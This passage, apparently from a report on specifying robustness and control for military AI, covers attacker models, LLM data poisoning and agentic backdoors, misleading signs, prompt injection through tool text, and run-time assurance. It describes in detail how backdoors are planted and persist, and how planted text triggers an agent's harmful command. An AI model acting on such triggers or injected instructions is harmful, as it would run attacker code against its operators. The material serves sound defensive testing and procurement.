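Unlike weather and wear, an enemy can study a defence and try whatever the supplier's tests left out. A requirement for adversarial robustness therefore has to describe the attacker as carefully as the stop requirement described the duty officer.

### Describing the attacker

A threat model, or attacker model, describes what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, and whether the attacker learns from failed attempts. The requirement also has to state how much performance loss the buyer will tolerate.

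DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access an attacker may have to a model: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. The document answers bidders' questions about a programme that attacks military AI in field exercises. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. DARPA doesn't define hidden-box, but it was answering a bidder's question about "no box" access, which usually means the attacker cannot even query the model. If the headquarters builds its planning assistant on an open-weight model, it should assume an attacker close to the white-box level, because the enemy can download the same parameters.

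An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. An enemy might have every parameter but no way to send the assistant a message, or might know nothing about the model but have a depot clerk's password. The amount of computing an attack needs also matters, since an attack that takes a month to compute may be useless against a convoy that leaves tonight. SABER does not limit its attackers' computing but counts it when scoring them.

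When suppliers test robustness, they most often leave out the attacker's ability to adapt. Suppose a supplier sends the assistant 1,000 hostile messages from a public collection, the assistant resists 990, and the supplier reports 99% robustness. An enemy who runs the same test on a copy of the assistant will send only the ten messages that worked.

How much loss is tolerable depends on the mission. A slower schedule may be acceptable during an attack, while a convoy on the forbidden bridge may not be. Some harm also extends beyond the mission. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the attribution of blame between states.

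With invented figures, a requirement for the assistant could read:

> The assistant shall keep an attacker's chance of causing any movement request outside the officer's approved limits at or below 5%. The attacker controls one depot's account, has a copy of the foundation model but not the assistant's instructions, and may send up to 100 messages over seven days, adapting each to the schedules produced by earlier messages. During the attack, the assistant shall complete at least 90% of the plans it would complete without an attack.

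The requirement "the assistant shall be robust to false reports" does not specify how strong an attack the assistant must withstand. Two testers could both follow this wording and reach opposite results, because one who sends random typing errors will probably pass the product, while one with white-box access and a month of computing will probably fail it.

### Why 1% is a poor pass mark

The requirement should state the number of tries because repeated tries make a successful attack more likely. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

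| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk at 5% over 100 tries, the assistant must limit an attacker's success rate to about 0.05% per try, or one in 1,950. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 tries without a success, compared with 299 for the stop command.

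Real tries are rarely independent. Repeating a failed message may achieve nothing if the assistant always responds the same way, and an attacker who learns from each failure improves over time. Testers can avoid assuming independence between tries by treating a whole campaign of 100 adaptive tries as one trial. They then need 59 independent campaigns without a successful attack to show, at the same confidence, that the risk per campaign is below 5%. This takes 5,900 messages, hardly more than before, and the result covers an attacker who adapts.

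If failed attacks can be detected, the limit on an attacker's success rate per try can be less strict. Suppose each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting the headquarters, which then permanently blocks the account. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, however many tries were planned. A buyer may find it cheaper to pay for such an alarm than for a model that is twenty times harder to fool. The alarm helps little if one success is catastrophic, or if the attacker can practise on a private copy.

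### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the buyer receives it. In data poisoning, someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Developers train foundation models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,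 meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

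Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. This result is more relevant to the headquarters, which may fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples written by a contractor. However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models.

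Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in that company's own requests. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

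| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Scoring the best of 32 attempts is reasonable for a deployed agent, which may encounter a trigger many times, but it gives higher figures than scoring a single attempt. An average rate of about 8% per attempt is enough to produce 92.7% over 32 attempts, although the true average may be higher.

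A buyer's acceptance tests would probably have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

The experiment also suggests that a harmful command takes far more poisoned documents than gibberish does, so the figure of 250 may not apply to it. A 0.1% share amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. They did not test the much stronger file-path trigger at the lower rates.

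### Defences against poisoning

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups the defences by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour reliable examples or limit the effect of poisoned ones. After training, they can look for backdoors or suppress them if they have a small clean dataset and access to the model's parameters. A headquarters that rents a closed model can do none of this and depends on the supplier's evidence.

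Poisoned documents are difficult to filter out because they can look ordinary. The most effective documents in the 2026 experiment presented the trigger and command as routine facts in technical prose, so a filter that searched for imitation chatbot conversations would have missed them. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean agent training and 92.7% after the last.

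The AI Forge list of June 2026 assumes that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, so DARPA asks researchers for models that withstand some poisoned data. It suggests training methods that limit how far any suspect subset of the data can influence behaviour, and behavioural tests sensitive enough to expose a backdoor when nobody can find the documents that caused it. It also wants researchers to specify whether the attacker they are defending against corrupts the first, middle or last stage of training, which buyers could already ask suppliers to do.

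A buyer can also limit what a poisoned agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, giving it minimal permissions and screening its commands before they run. They did not test these measures, but the reasoning is sound because the backdoor does harm only when the agent acts, whatever the trigger. If their agent had been unable to contact unfamiliar servers, the command would have failed.

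### Altered objects and sensor inputs

Attacks on a working system's inputs are older and better known. By 2014, researchers had shown that someone who controls the input to an AI model can manipulate its output. In an example DARPA cited in 2019, small changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A printed sticker, known as an adversarial patch, might hide an object from a detector or make the detector mistake a tank for a school bus.

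Newer vehicles use models that read text as well as images, so attackers can also mislead them with written words. Burbano and colleagues put signs with misleading words in view of such models and used an algorithm to optimise the wording, colour and placement. They needed no access to the vehicle's software. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that a sign led a drone to choose a crowded roof over an empty one in 68.1% of cases in a simulated emergency landing, and in 92% of cases in a more interactive simulation. Attacks on DriveLM, a driving system, succeeded 81.8% of the time. Plain signs often had no effect, so a test with a few handmade signs would have understated the risk.

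The driving model recognised the pedestrians but still selected a turn towards them, because it treated words on a sign as an order. The older stickers cause a model to misidentify an object, which developers can address by improving recognition. This vehicle would pass a requirement for "95% detection of pedestrians under attack" because its error was not in recognition.

### Hostile text reaching an agent through its tools

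An enemy can also attack the planning assistant through the text it reads, by planting instructions in depot messages, database notes or web pages. Engineers call this prompt injection.

To simulate this, Hu and colleagues hid the rare string in material that an agent might come across during routine work, such as a support ticket, a chat message or the end of a log file. The rest of the task was harmless. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 10.5% of requests, and on 12.5% when the string was at a random point in the task. With neutral text in place of the string, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and unpoisoned models never did.

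The attack therefore needed both a poisoned model and planted text. The figures do not measure how often a clean model would obey a persuasive enemy message, so a buyer should test that separately, with attackers who write in the style of real depot reports.

The most reliable protection for the assistant is a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A short conventional program can reject any movement request that uses the forbidden bridge, whatever the assistant has read. But it cannot detect a false fuel figure, because the resulting plan breaks no rule. The headquarters therefore needs a second source for fuel figures, such as delivery records, or a clerk who calls the depot when a figure changes sharply.

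### What GARD left behind

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on deceptive inputs that Google researchers contributed to. Existing defences tended to stop only the attack their designers had in mind, and GARD sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often trusted a defence until it failed against a slightly different attack.

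GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Others remain publicly available, according to DARPA's *GARD* programme page. Armory is a virtual testbed for repeating attacks on a defence, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. APRICOT is a dataset for testing printed patches against object detectors. A collection from Google Research contains defences already known to be broken, so that evaluators can practise finding the flaws. GARD started from the premise that defences built for known attacks do not last, so these testing tools may be its most durable product.

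### SABER's red team

GARD's testbed was virtual, and most published attacks come from laboratories where the researcher controls the data and can inspect the model. On a battlefield, a patch on a moving vehicle has to work despite glare, rain and changing angles. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, this is why the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Laboratory success rates could overstate the danger from any one technique, but they could also understate the danger from an enemy who combines several.

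SABER is a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bastian (2025), the programme manager, hypothesises in the slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that a red team will assess military AI systems more effectively if it has the best available physical, cyber, electronic-warfare and AI-specific techniques. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that earlier work concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, sensors, data links and training pipeline.

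DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the work among three teams. In the first, several contractors develop attack techniques and one combines them into a common toolkit. The second supplies existing AI-enabled vehicles as targets. The third, drawn from government and its research centres, runs the exercises, works out how to use the toolkit and measures the damage. The first and third teams together form the red team.

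Two exercises each last nine months and include four experiments of about a week each. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a driverless ground vehicle crossing terrain to a goal. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle is likely to have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar, so an attack on it may have to deceive several sensors at once. The drones probably have only cameras and thermal sensors.

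SABER's red team gets no passwords or model parameters before an attack, although the experiments will vary how much it knows. It may break into a computer to alter the images a model receives, but not to take over the steering directly, because SABER studies only attacks that work through the AI. The exercises will include poisoned training data, but the vehicle's owners may not retrain on it. The experiments will also examine how easily defenders could notice an attack.

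DARPA scores the red team with one number:

effectiveness = 1 / (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights wP, wT and wC add up to 1. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the targets for the next three are improvements of 10%, 20% and 40%.

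Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack leaves a vehicle at 80% of its normal speed (P = 0.8), with T = 0.7 and C = 0.6. The average is 0.7, so effectiveness is 1.43. Nine months later P is unchanged, but T has fallen to 0.4 and C to 0.3. The average is now 0.5 and effectiveness is 2.0, which is 40% higher. The red team has met its final target without slowing the vehicle any further. This is a fair measure of a red team, because a cheap, fast attack is a greater threat than a slow one. But a buyer who wants to know how the vehicle will perform needs P, T and C separately.

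The slides describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational security risk. This is confusing because the inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low value means high risk.

### SABER's progress and limits

DARPA had planned to start SABER in November 2025 but awarded contracts later. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4.7 million the same month (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

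If the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. No results are public. Detailed results may never be released, because the work goes up to the SECRET level and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

SABER also excludes generative models, so it will not test a planning assistant, which would interest the headquarters. It covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data (by recognising an obstacle, for example). If SABER succeeds, it will show how to measure a weakness. DARPA will pass feedback to the vehicles' owners, but the programme does not include making the vehicles more robust, so somebody else would have to fund that work.

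The method is still worth copying. A small red team could attack the assistant through depot accounts, map updates and the fine-tuning data at several levels of access, and record how long each successful attack took to prepare. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the exercises as more than one-off checks, and the red team would also need to repeat its attacks on the assistant as enemy techniques improve.

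### Adaptive attackers and credible benchmarks

Automation could let an attacker make a very large number of tries. In its challenge on adaptive adversaries, AI Forge describes an AI attacker that launches thousands of probes per second and learns from each. At 1,000 independent tries per second, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of working on each try would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 17 minutes. No plausible improvement in the model alone can offset that many tries. But a depot has little reason to send more than a few messages a minute, so a simple rate limit on each account would remove most of the attacker's advantage.

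DARPA asks for richer models of what an adversary knows and wants over a long campaign, and for defences that use these models to recognise probing and respond in proportion to the risk. The defence should force the attacker to spend more time and resources while the mission continues. SABER's time and cost measures could help score this. If a defence leaves an attack's effect unchanged but raises the preparation time from an hour to a week, a robustness percentage would not show the gain.

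The challenge on benchmarks calls for a common classification of attacks, uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, and test suites with realistic threat models. DARPA wants results credible enough to support certification, and borrows criteria such as repeatability and validity from cybersecurity. These two criteria are hard to combine because suppliers can tune their products to a repeatable, fixed set of attacks, while a skilled red team gives a more valid result but another team might have found a different flaw. For now, a buyer can use a fixed set to compare versions of a product and an adaptive red team to decide whether to accept it.

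A benchmark that attacks one unchanging model would not cover subverted members of an agent group or systems that keep learning in service. The June list treats these two cases separately.

### What robustness costs in ordinary use

Opponents of strict robustness requirements object that hardening a system against rare attacks makes it worse at everyday work. This effect is well established in image recognition, where training a model on attacked images commonly makes it less accurate on clean ones. For agents, the drawbacks are more often delay and needless blocking. In its challenge on containing agents, DARPA acknowledges that checking every action before it runs can cause prohibitive delays at scale, and it asks for adaptive defences that work "without collapsing usability". It gives no measurements of delay or needless blocking. SABER is unlikely to produce any, since it does not develop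 defences.

Suppose the headquarters receives 2,000 messages a day, five of them hostile, and a filter stops 95% of hostile messages and 2% of honest ones. On an average day it holds back about five hostile messages and 40 honest ones, so about eight in nine of the messages a clerk reviews will be harmless. If nobody reviews them, the assistant plans without 40 genuine reports, which may do more damage than the hostile messages would have done.

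Some defences take much less time. If the assistant takes 1,000 actions in a day and each check lasts two seconds, checking them all adds 33 minutes. If only 50 of those actions can send a message or move a vehicle, checking just those adds less than two minutes. DARPA suggests this kind of split, in which high-stakes actions need approval in advance and the rest are audited later. It works only if someone has classified the actions correctly, and an attacker will look for a harmful action that isn't checked in advance.

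The type of attack also limits which defences are practical. A filter could delete a rare string from incoming text with almost no downside. But Hu and colleagues point out that removing ordinary file paths would make the agent less useful, so they favour checking its actions instead.

The objection is therefore a good reason for the requirement to also limit how much the defences can reduce ordinary performance. The buyer could run the assistant on the same 200 ordinary planning problems with and without its defences, and allow the score to fall by at most two percentage points and the average planning time to rise by at most 10%. Without such limits, a supplier could pass every attack test with an assistant that rejects most of its mail.

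## Keeping control when conditions change or links fail

Dust, mud, broken sensors and dead radios can make an AI system fail even when nobody is trying to deceive it, and an enemy can cause some of these problems with a jammer. Suppose the headquarters moves part of its fuel in driverless trucks. Each truck detects obstacles with cameras and lidar, follows a route from the planning assistant and reports to an operator by radio. The developers tested the trucks on dry tracks with a good radio link. On operations, a truck may have to drive through smoke with a cracked lens and no radio contact, on a road that shelling has changed since it was last mapped.

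### Noticing that conditions have changed

Perception systems often fail without warning. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar-based object detection, describes how a detector can miss a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle while otherwise appearing reliable. The planning software receives no indication that anything is missing, so the truck keeps driving.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitors that could catch such failures into three types and applies them to software that locates the runway during a landing. One type checks whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of use. In the truck, it would compare speed, slope and the time since the last radio message with their limits. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for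 inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model itself is wrong, such as an object that disappears between one image and the next.

The truck needs more than one type of monitor. Engineers can measure slope, but they can't measure many other conditions directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which takes it outside its ODD whatever the weather. An out-of-distribution monitor might catch the sign, but unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error because, as Dario and colleagues explain, a model may cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A truck that stopped for every unfamiliar image would often stop needlessly and would still hit some obstacles.

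Detectors miss some kinds of change more often than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander flown by a trained controller. Several detectors were highly accurate on corrupted observations and on regime switches, in which the data change abruptly to a different pattern. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of the controller's actions remained difficult to detect. Both matter to military users, because a jammed link delays data and damaged steering changes the effect of a command. A delayed position report is hard to spot because it looks like a current one. The simulation is too simple to supply miss rates for a truck, but it suggests which failures a buyer should test most.

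Miss rates also depend on how many false alarms the user will accept. A truck that checks its surroundings twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the truck will stop needlessly about seven times an hour. Reducing that to one stop in ten hours requires a false-alarm rate of one in 72,000 checks, and with the stricter alarm threshold the truck will miss more real problems.

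Combining evidence over time can help. *TRIM* reports that tracking a detector's activations across successive frames identified failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used single frames. One of the methods that Mittag and colleagues tested, the cumulative sum, shows why. It keeps a running score:

new score = old score + reading − normal level − allowance (never below zero)

Suppose the truck's lidar normally loses 2% of its returns, the allowance is 1, and dust raises the loss to 5%. An alarm set to go off at a single reading of 10% would not trigger. The running score rises by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 with each reading and reaches an alarm level of 12 after six readings, or three seconds. The method is worse at detecting brief faults, because a single reading of 9% adds only 6 and the score then falls by 1 with each normal reading.

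A contract should set a separate maximum miss rate for each condition that matters, such as heavy dust, a dead camera or messages that arrive five seconds late. It should also limit needless stops and detection time, since a truck travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds.

### Choosing what to do next

Once a truck has detected a problem, it has several possible responses, and each can make matters worse.

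| Response | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The fault is brief or the task nearly complete | Errors grow while nobody can correct them |
| Ask the operator | The link works and there is time for an answer | The answer comes too late or not at all |
| Slow down | The sensors cannot see as far as usual | A slow truck is an easier target |
| Return | The route back is known and open | Jamming may have disabled navigation |
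| Stop | Standing still is safe | The truck blocks the road or sits in enemy view |
| Use a simpler function | A trusted function covers the situation | It may protect the truck but abandon the delivery |

The right response to a lost link depends heavily on circumstances, as a fictional case study by the European Defence Agency shows. A drone operator selects an enemy armoured vehicle and approves an autonomous attack. The video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the target, and she can no longer abort the attack or tell whether the drone is continuing it. The study lists four possible responses: abort, continue to the target, hover until the link returns, or self-destruct. Continuing would be dangerous near her own troops, because the drone's AI cannot tell friend from foe when both sides use similar equipment. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover and would have to circle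 instead.

An enemy can also learn the fallback and trigger it deliberately. If every truck stops or returns to base when its radio fails, an enemy with a cheap jammer can halt the convoy or turn it back without firing a shot. Testers should therefore include an opponent who knows the fallback rules, and measure how many deliveries still arrive.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers have developed the option of a simpler function furthest, under the name run-time assurance. They leave the complicated main controller unverified and surround it with simple parts that they can verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted backup. In a truck approaching a ravine, they would work as follows:

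1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 10 metres per second".
2. The monitor reads the truck's position and speed and predicts its state at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. The switching rule tests whether the backup could still keep the truck safe from that predicted state.
4. If so, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup replaces it and brakes.
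5. Control returns to the main controller once the danger has passed or, in a "latched" design, once a separate release condition holds, such as an operator's approval.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule in one line:

command sent = main command if the predicted next state is safe, otherwise backup command

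A vehicle is safe only while its controller can still prevent an accident. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but no controller can stop it in time. If a truck heading for a ravine at 10 metres per second can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. With checks every half second, it may travel another 5 metres before the next one, so the backup has to take over if the ravine is less than 17.5 metres away. In mud that halves the braking force, the truck needs 25 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes dry ground will trigger the backup too late to keep it out of the ravine. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the monitor models the vehicle and its surroundings.

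The backup also must not be prone to the same failures as the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults shared by several learned components. For example, a second copy of the same obstacle detector would probably miss the same pedestrian.

Run-time assurance is already in service on US F-16 fighters, which have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

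Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The risk of false alarms explains this order. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore wanted the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted.

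Newer designs blend commands to avoid an abrupt switch. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use the rule:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup's weight, λ, is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If the pilot commands 3 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives a command for 2.5 g. In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points over five flights on the X-62A, a modified F-16, while the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits, although it bobbed up and down near the altitude limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complex way than those in the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

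In these flights, run-time assurance supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports the closest test with a learned controller. In a detailed simulation of the same aircraft, run-time assurance steered it away from a collision while a neural network was flying.

Flight limits suit this method because instruments measure altitude directly, engineers can predict the aircraft's next few seconds of motion well, and a level turn keeps it safe while somebody decides what to do. Open-ended planning by a language model lacks these advantages. No instrument measures whether a plan serves the commander's intent, and a bad movement request may not cause harm until hours later. Falling back on the last approved plan also becomes less safe as the enemy moves. Engineers can still protect the parts of planning that resemble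 flight limits, as with the conventional program that rejects any request to use the forbidden bridge.

### How late a stop order arrives

Suppose a truck's controller acts every half second and the radio link has a four-second delay. When the operator presses "stop", the controller takes 4 / 0.5 = 8 more actions before the order arrives. At 10 metres per second, the truck travels 40 metres before it starts to brake.

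The video may also take four seconds to reach the operator. If it does, and the operator needs two seconds to react, the truck takes 20 actions and travels 100 metres between the first visible error and the arrival of the order. Halving the operator's reaction time would prevent only two of those actions. A software agent that acts ten times a second would take 100 actions in the same period.

Any action that could do irreversible harm within those ten seconds needs a decision beforehand. The headquarters should settle which actions require approval before they start, how long an approval lasts, how long the link must be silent before it counts as lost, what the truck does then, and who may restart it. The European Defence Agency calls this a "human-before-the-loop" approach, because people set the rules and recovery priorities before the link fails.

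If the link fails, the truck can't receive a stop order, so it has to react to the loss of signal. One method is to give the truck a permission that expires, which the operator's console renews every second. After six seconds without a renewal the truck slows down, and after 30 it pulls over at the next place on an approved list. The operator can then work out what the truck is doing from the time since the link failed, even without video. The times are a compromise, since shorter ones make it easier for an enemy to slow or stop the truck by jamming the link, and longer ones leave a faulty truck on the road for longer.

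### What is missing for AI agents

One challenge in DARPA's AI Forge programme is intervening while an agent is working. DARPA asks for automated mechanisms that use signals from the agent's behaviour to correct it immediately without harming the mission. It suggests overriding the agent's system-level instructions, steering its activations or revoking its tools.

Revoking a tool is the most dependable of these controls because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it cannot repair a half-finished plan. An assistant that loses access to the message system may already have sent out two convoys but not the fuel they were supposed to meet. New instructions could repair the plan if the assistant followed them. Activation steering has produced uneven results even in laboratory tests.

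The challenge also requires the mechanism to work quickly and reliably with partial information, then return the agent to its intended path or pause it without disrupting a fast operation. Unlike an F-16, an agent still has no dependable signal that it is near a limit and no safe state for a half-finished plan. DARPA sets no maximum delay or error rate. A buyer could start by counting how many harmful actions an agent takes after it first departs from its orders and before the intervention takes effect, and how many interventions target agents that were doing nothing wrong.

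### Vehicles under electronic attack

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has tested autonomous vehicles against electronic attack in the field. Its TORVICE trial ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, according to Savage (2024). Australian defence scientists electronically attacked British and American robotic vehicles while the vehicles carried out missions. Some of the vehicles imitated launchers for long-range weapons, InnovationAus reports.

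*AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from Dstl, the British defence laboratory that took part, lists electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation among the attacks. It mentions "a large number of missions", such as route reconnaissance, and says the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) adds that the trial tested whether vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network.

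The three governments called the TORVICE trial a success, but they said only that they had demonstrated the integration of AI and autonomy for a test of resilience. The announcements do not give the share of missions completed, how often vehicles lost their links or what the vehicles did afterwards. The trial is therefore good evidence that such attacks can be part of a realistic trial, but it shows almost nothing about how well the vehicles withstood them. A buyer who wants to cite it should ask for the mission logs.

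### The X-62A and its successors

The most detailed public record of AI controlling a military vehicle comes from the X-62A, a two-seat aircraft that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. AI agents began flying it in late 2022. In September 2023 it flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, though the Air Force has classified who won. The two aircraft closed to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

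The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch from one autonomy algorithm to another in minutes. They sometimes loaded changes from a laptop beside the aircraft, or after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early simulations had left out the aircraft's structural limits, so before the live dogfights the team had to add rules against breaking it.

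The team could work at this pace because the aircraft's safety monitor stayed the same. The Air Current describes it as a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify such a mechanism again whenever the main controller changes. A buyer of driverless trucks could ask for the same arrangement, with frequent updates to the driving model and a separately approved braking monitor. Such monitors protect only against the hazards they cover, so an agent can stay within all 200 flight limits and still intercept the wrong aircraft.

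*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A programme for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026 with a test series called HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026)). Live data are harder to use than simulated feeds because they are noisy and incomplete (New Atlas, *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*).

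Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but does not give the number of attempts. Even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts would show only that the true success rate is above about 89%, at 95% confidence. The published accounts mention neither jamming nor a target that tried to escape.

A parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to controllability. It put another supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous systems within user-set limits. The Air Force's statement, in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not report how often the rules intervened or whether the agent ever broke a limit.

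The successor work uses ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one fitted with a conversion kit from the VENOM programme, which automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. The pilot stays in the cockpit and can move between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA's next programme, AIR, will use these aircraft to test several agents in combat beyond visual range. The programme's outgoing manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

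### Whether a person can take over in time

The X-62A flights make the strongest case for relying on a human supervisor. Two pilots were aboard during the flights before the dogfights, and a programme official said they never had to take over from the AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all of these tests rated as "low risk", no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a proposed formation flight that takes the same approach, combining run-time assurance with a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

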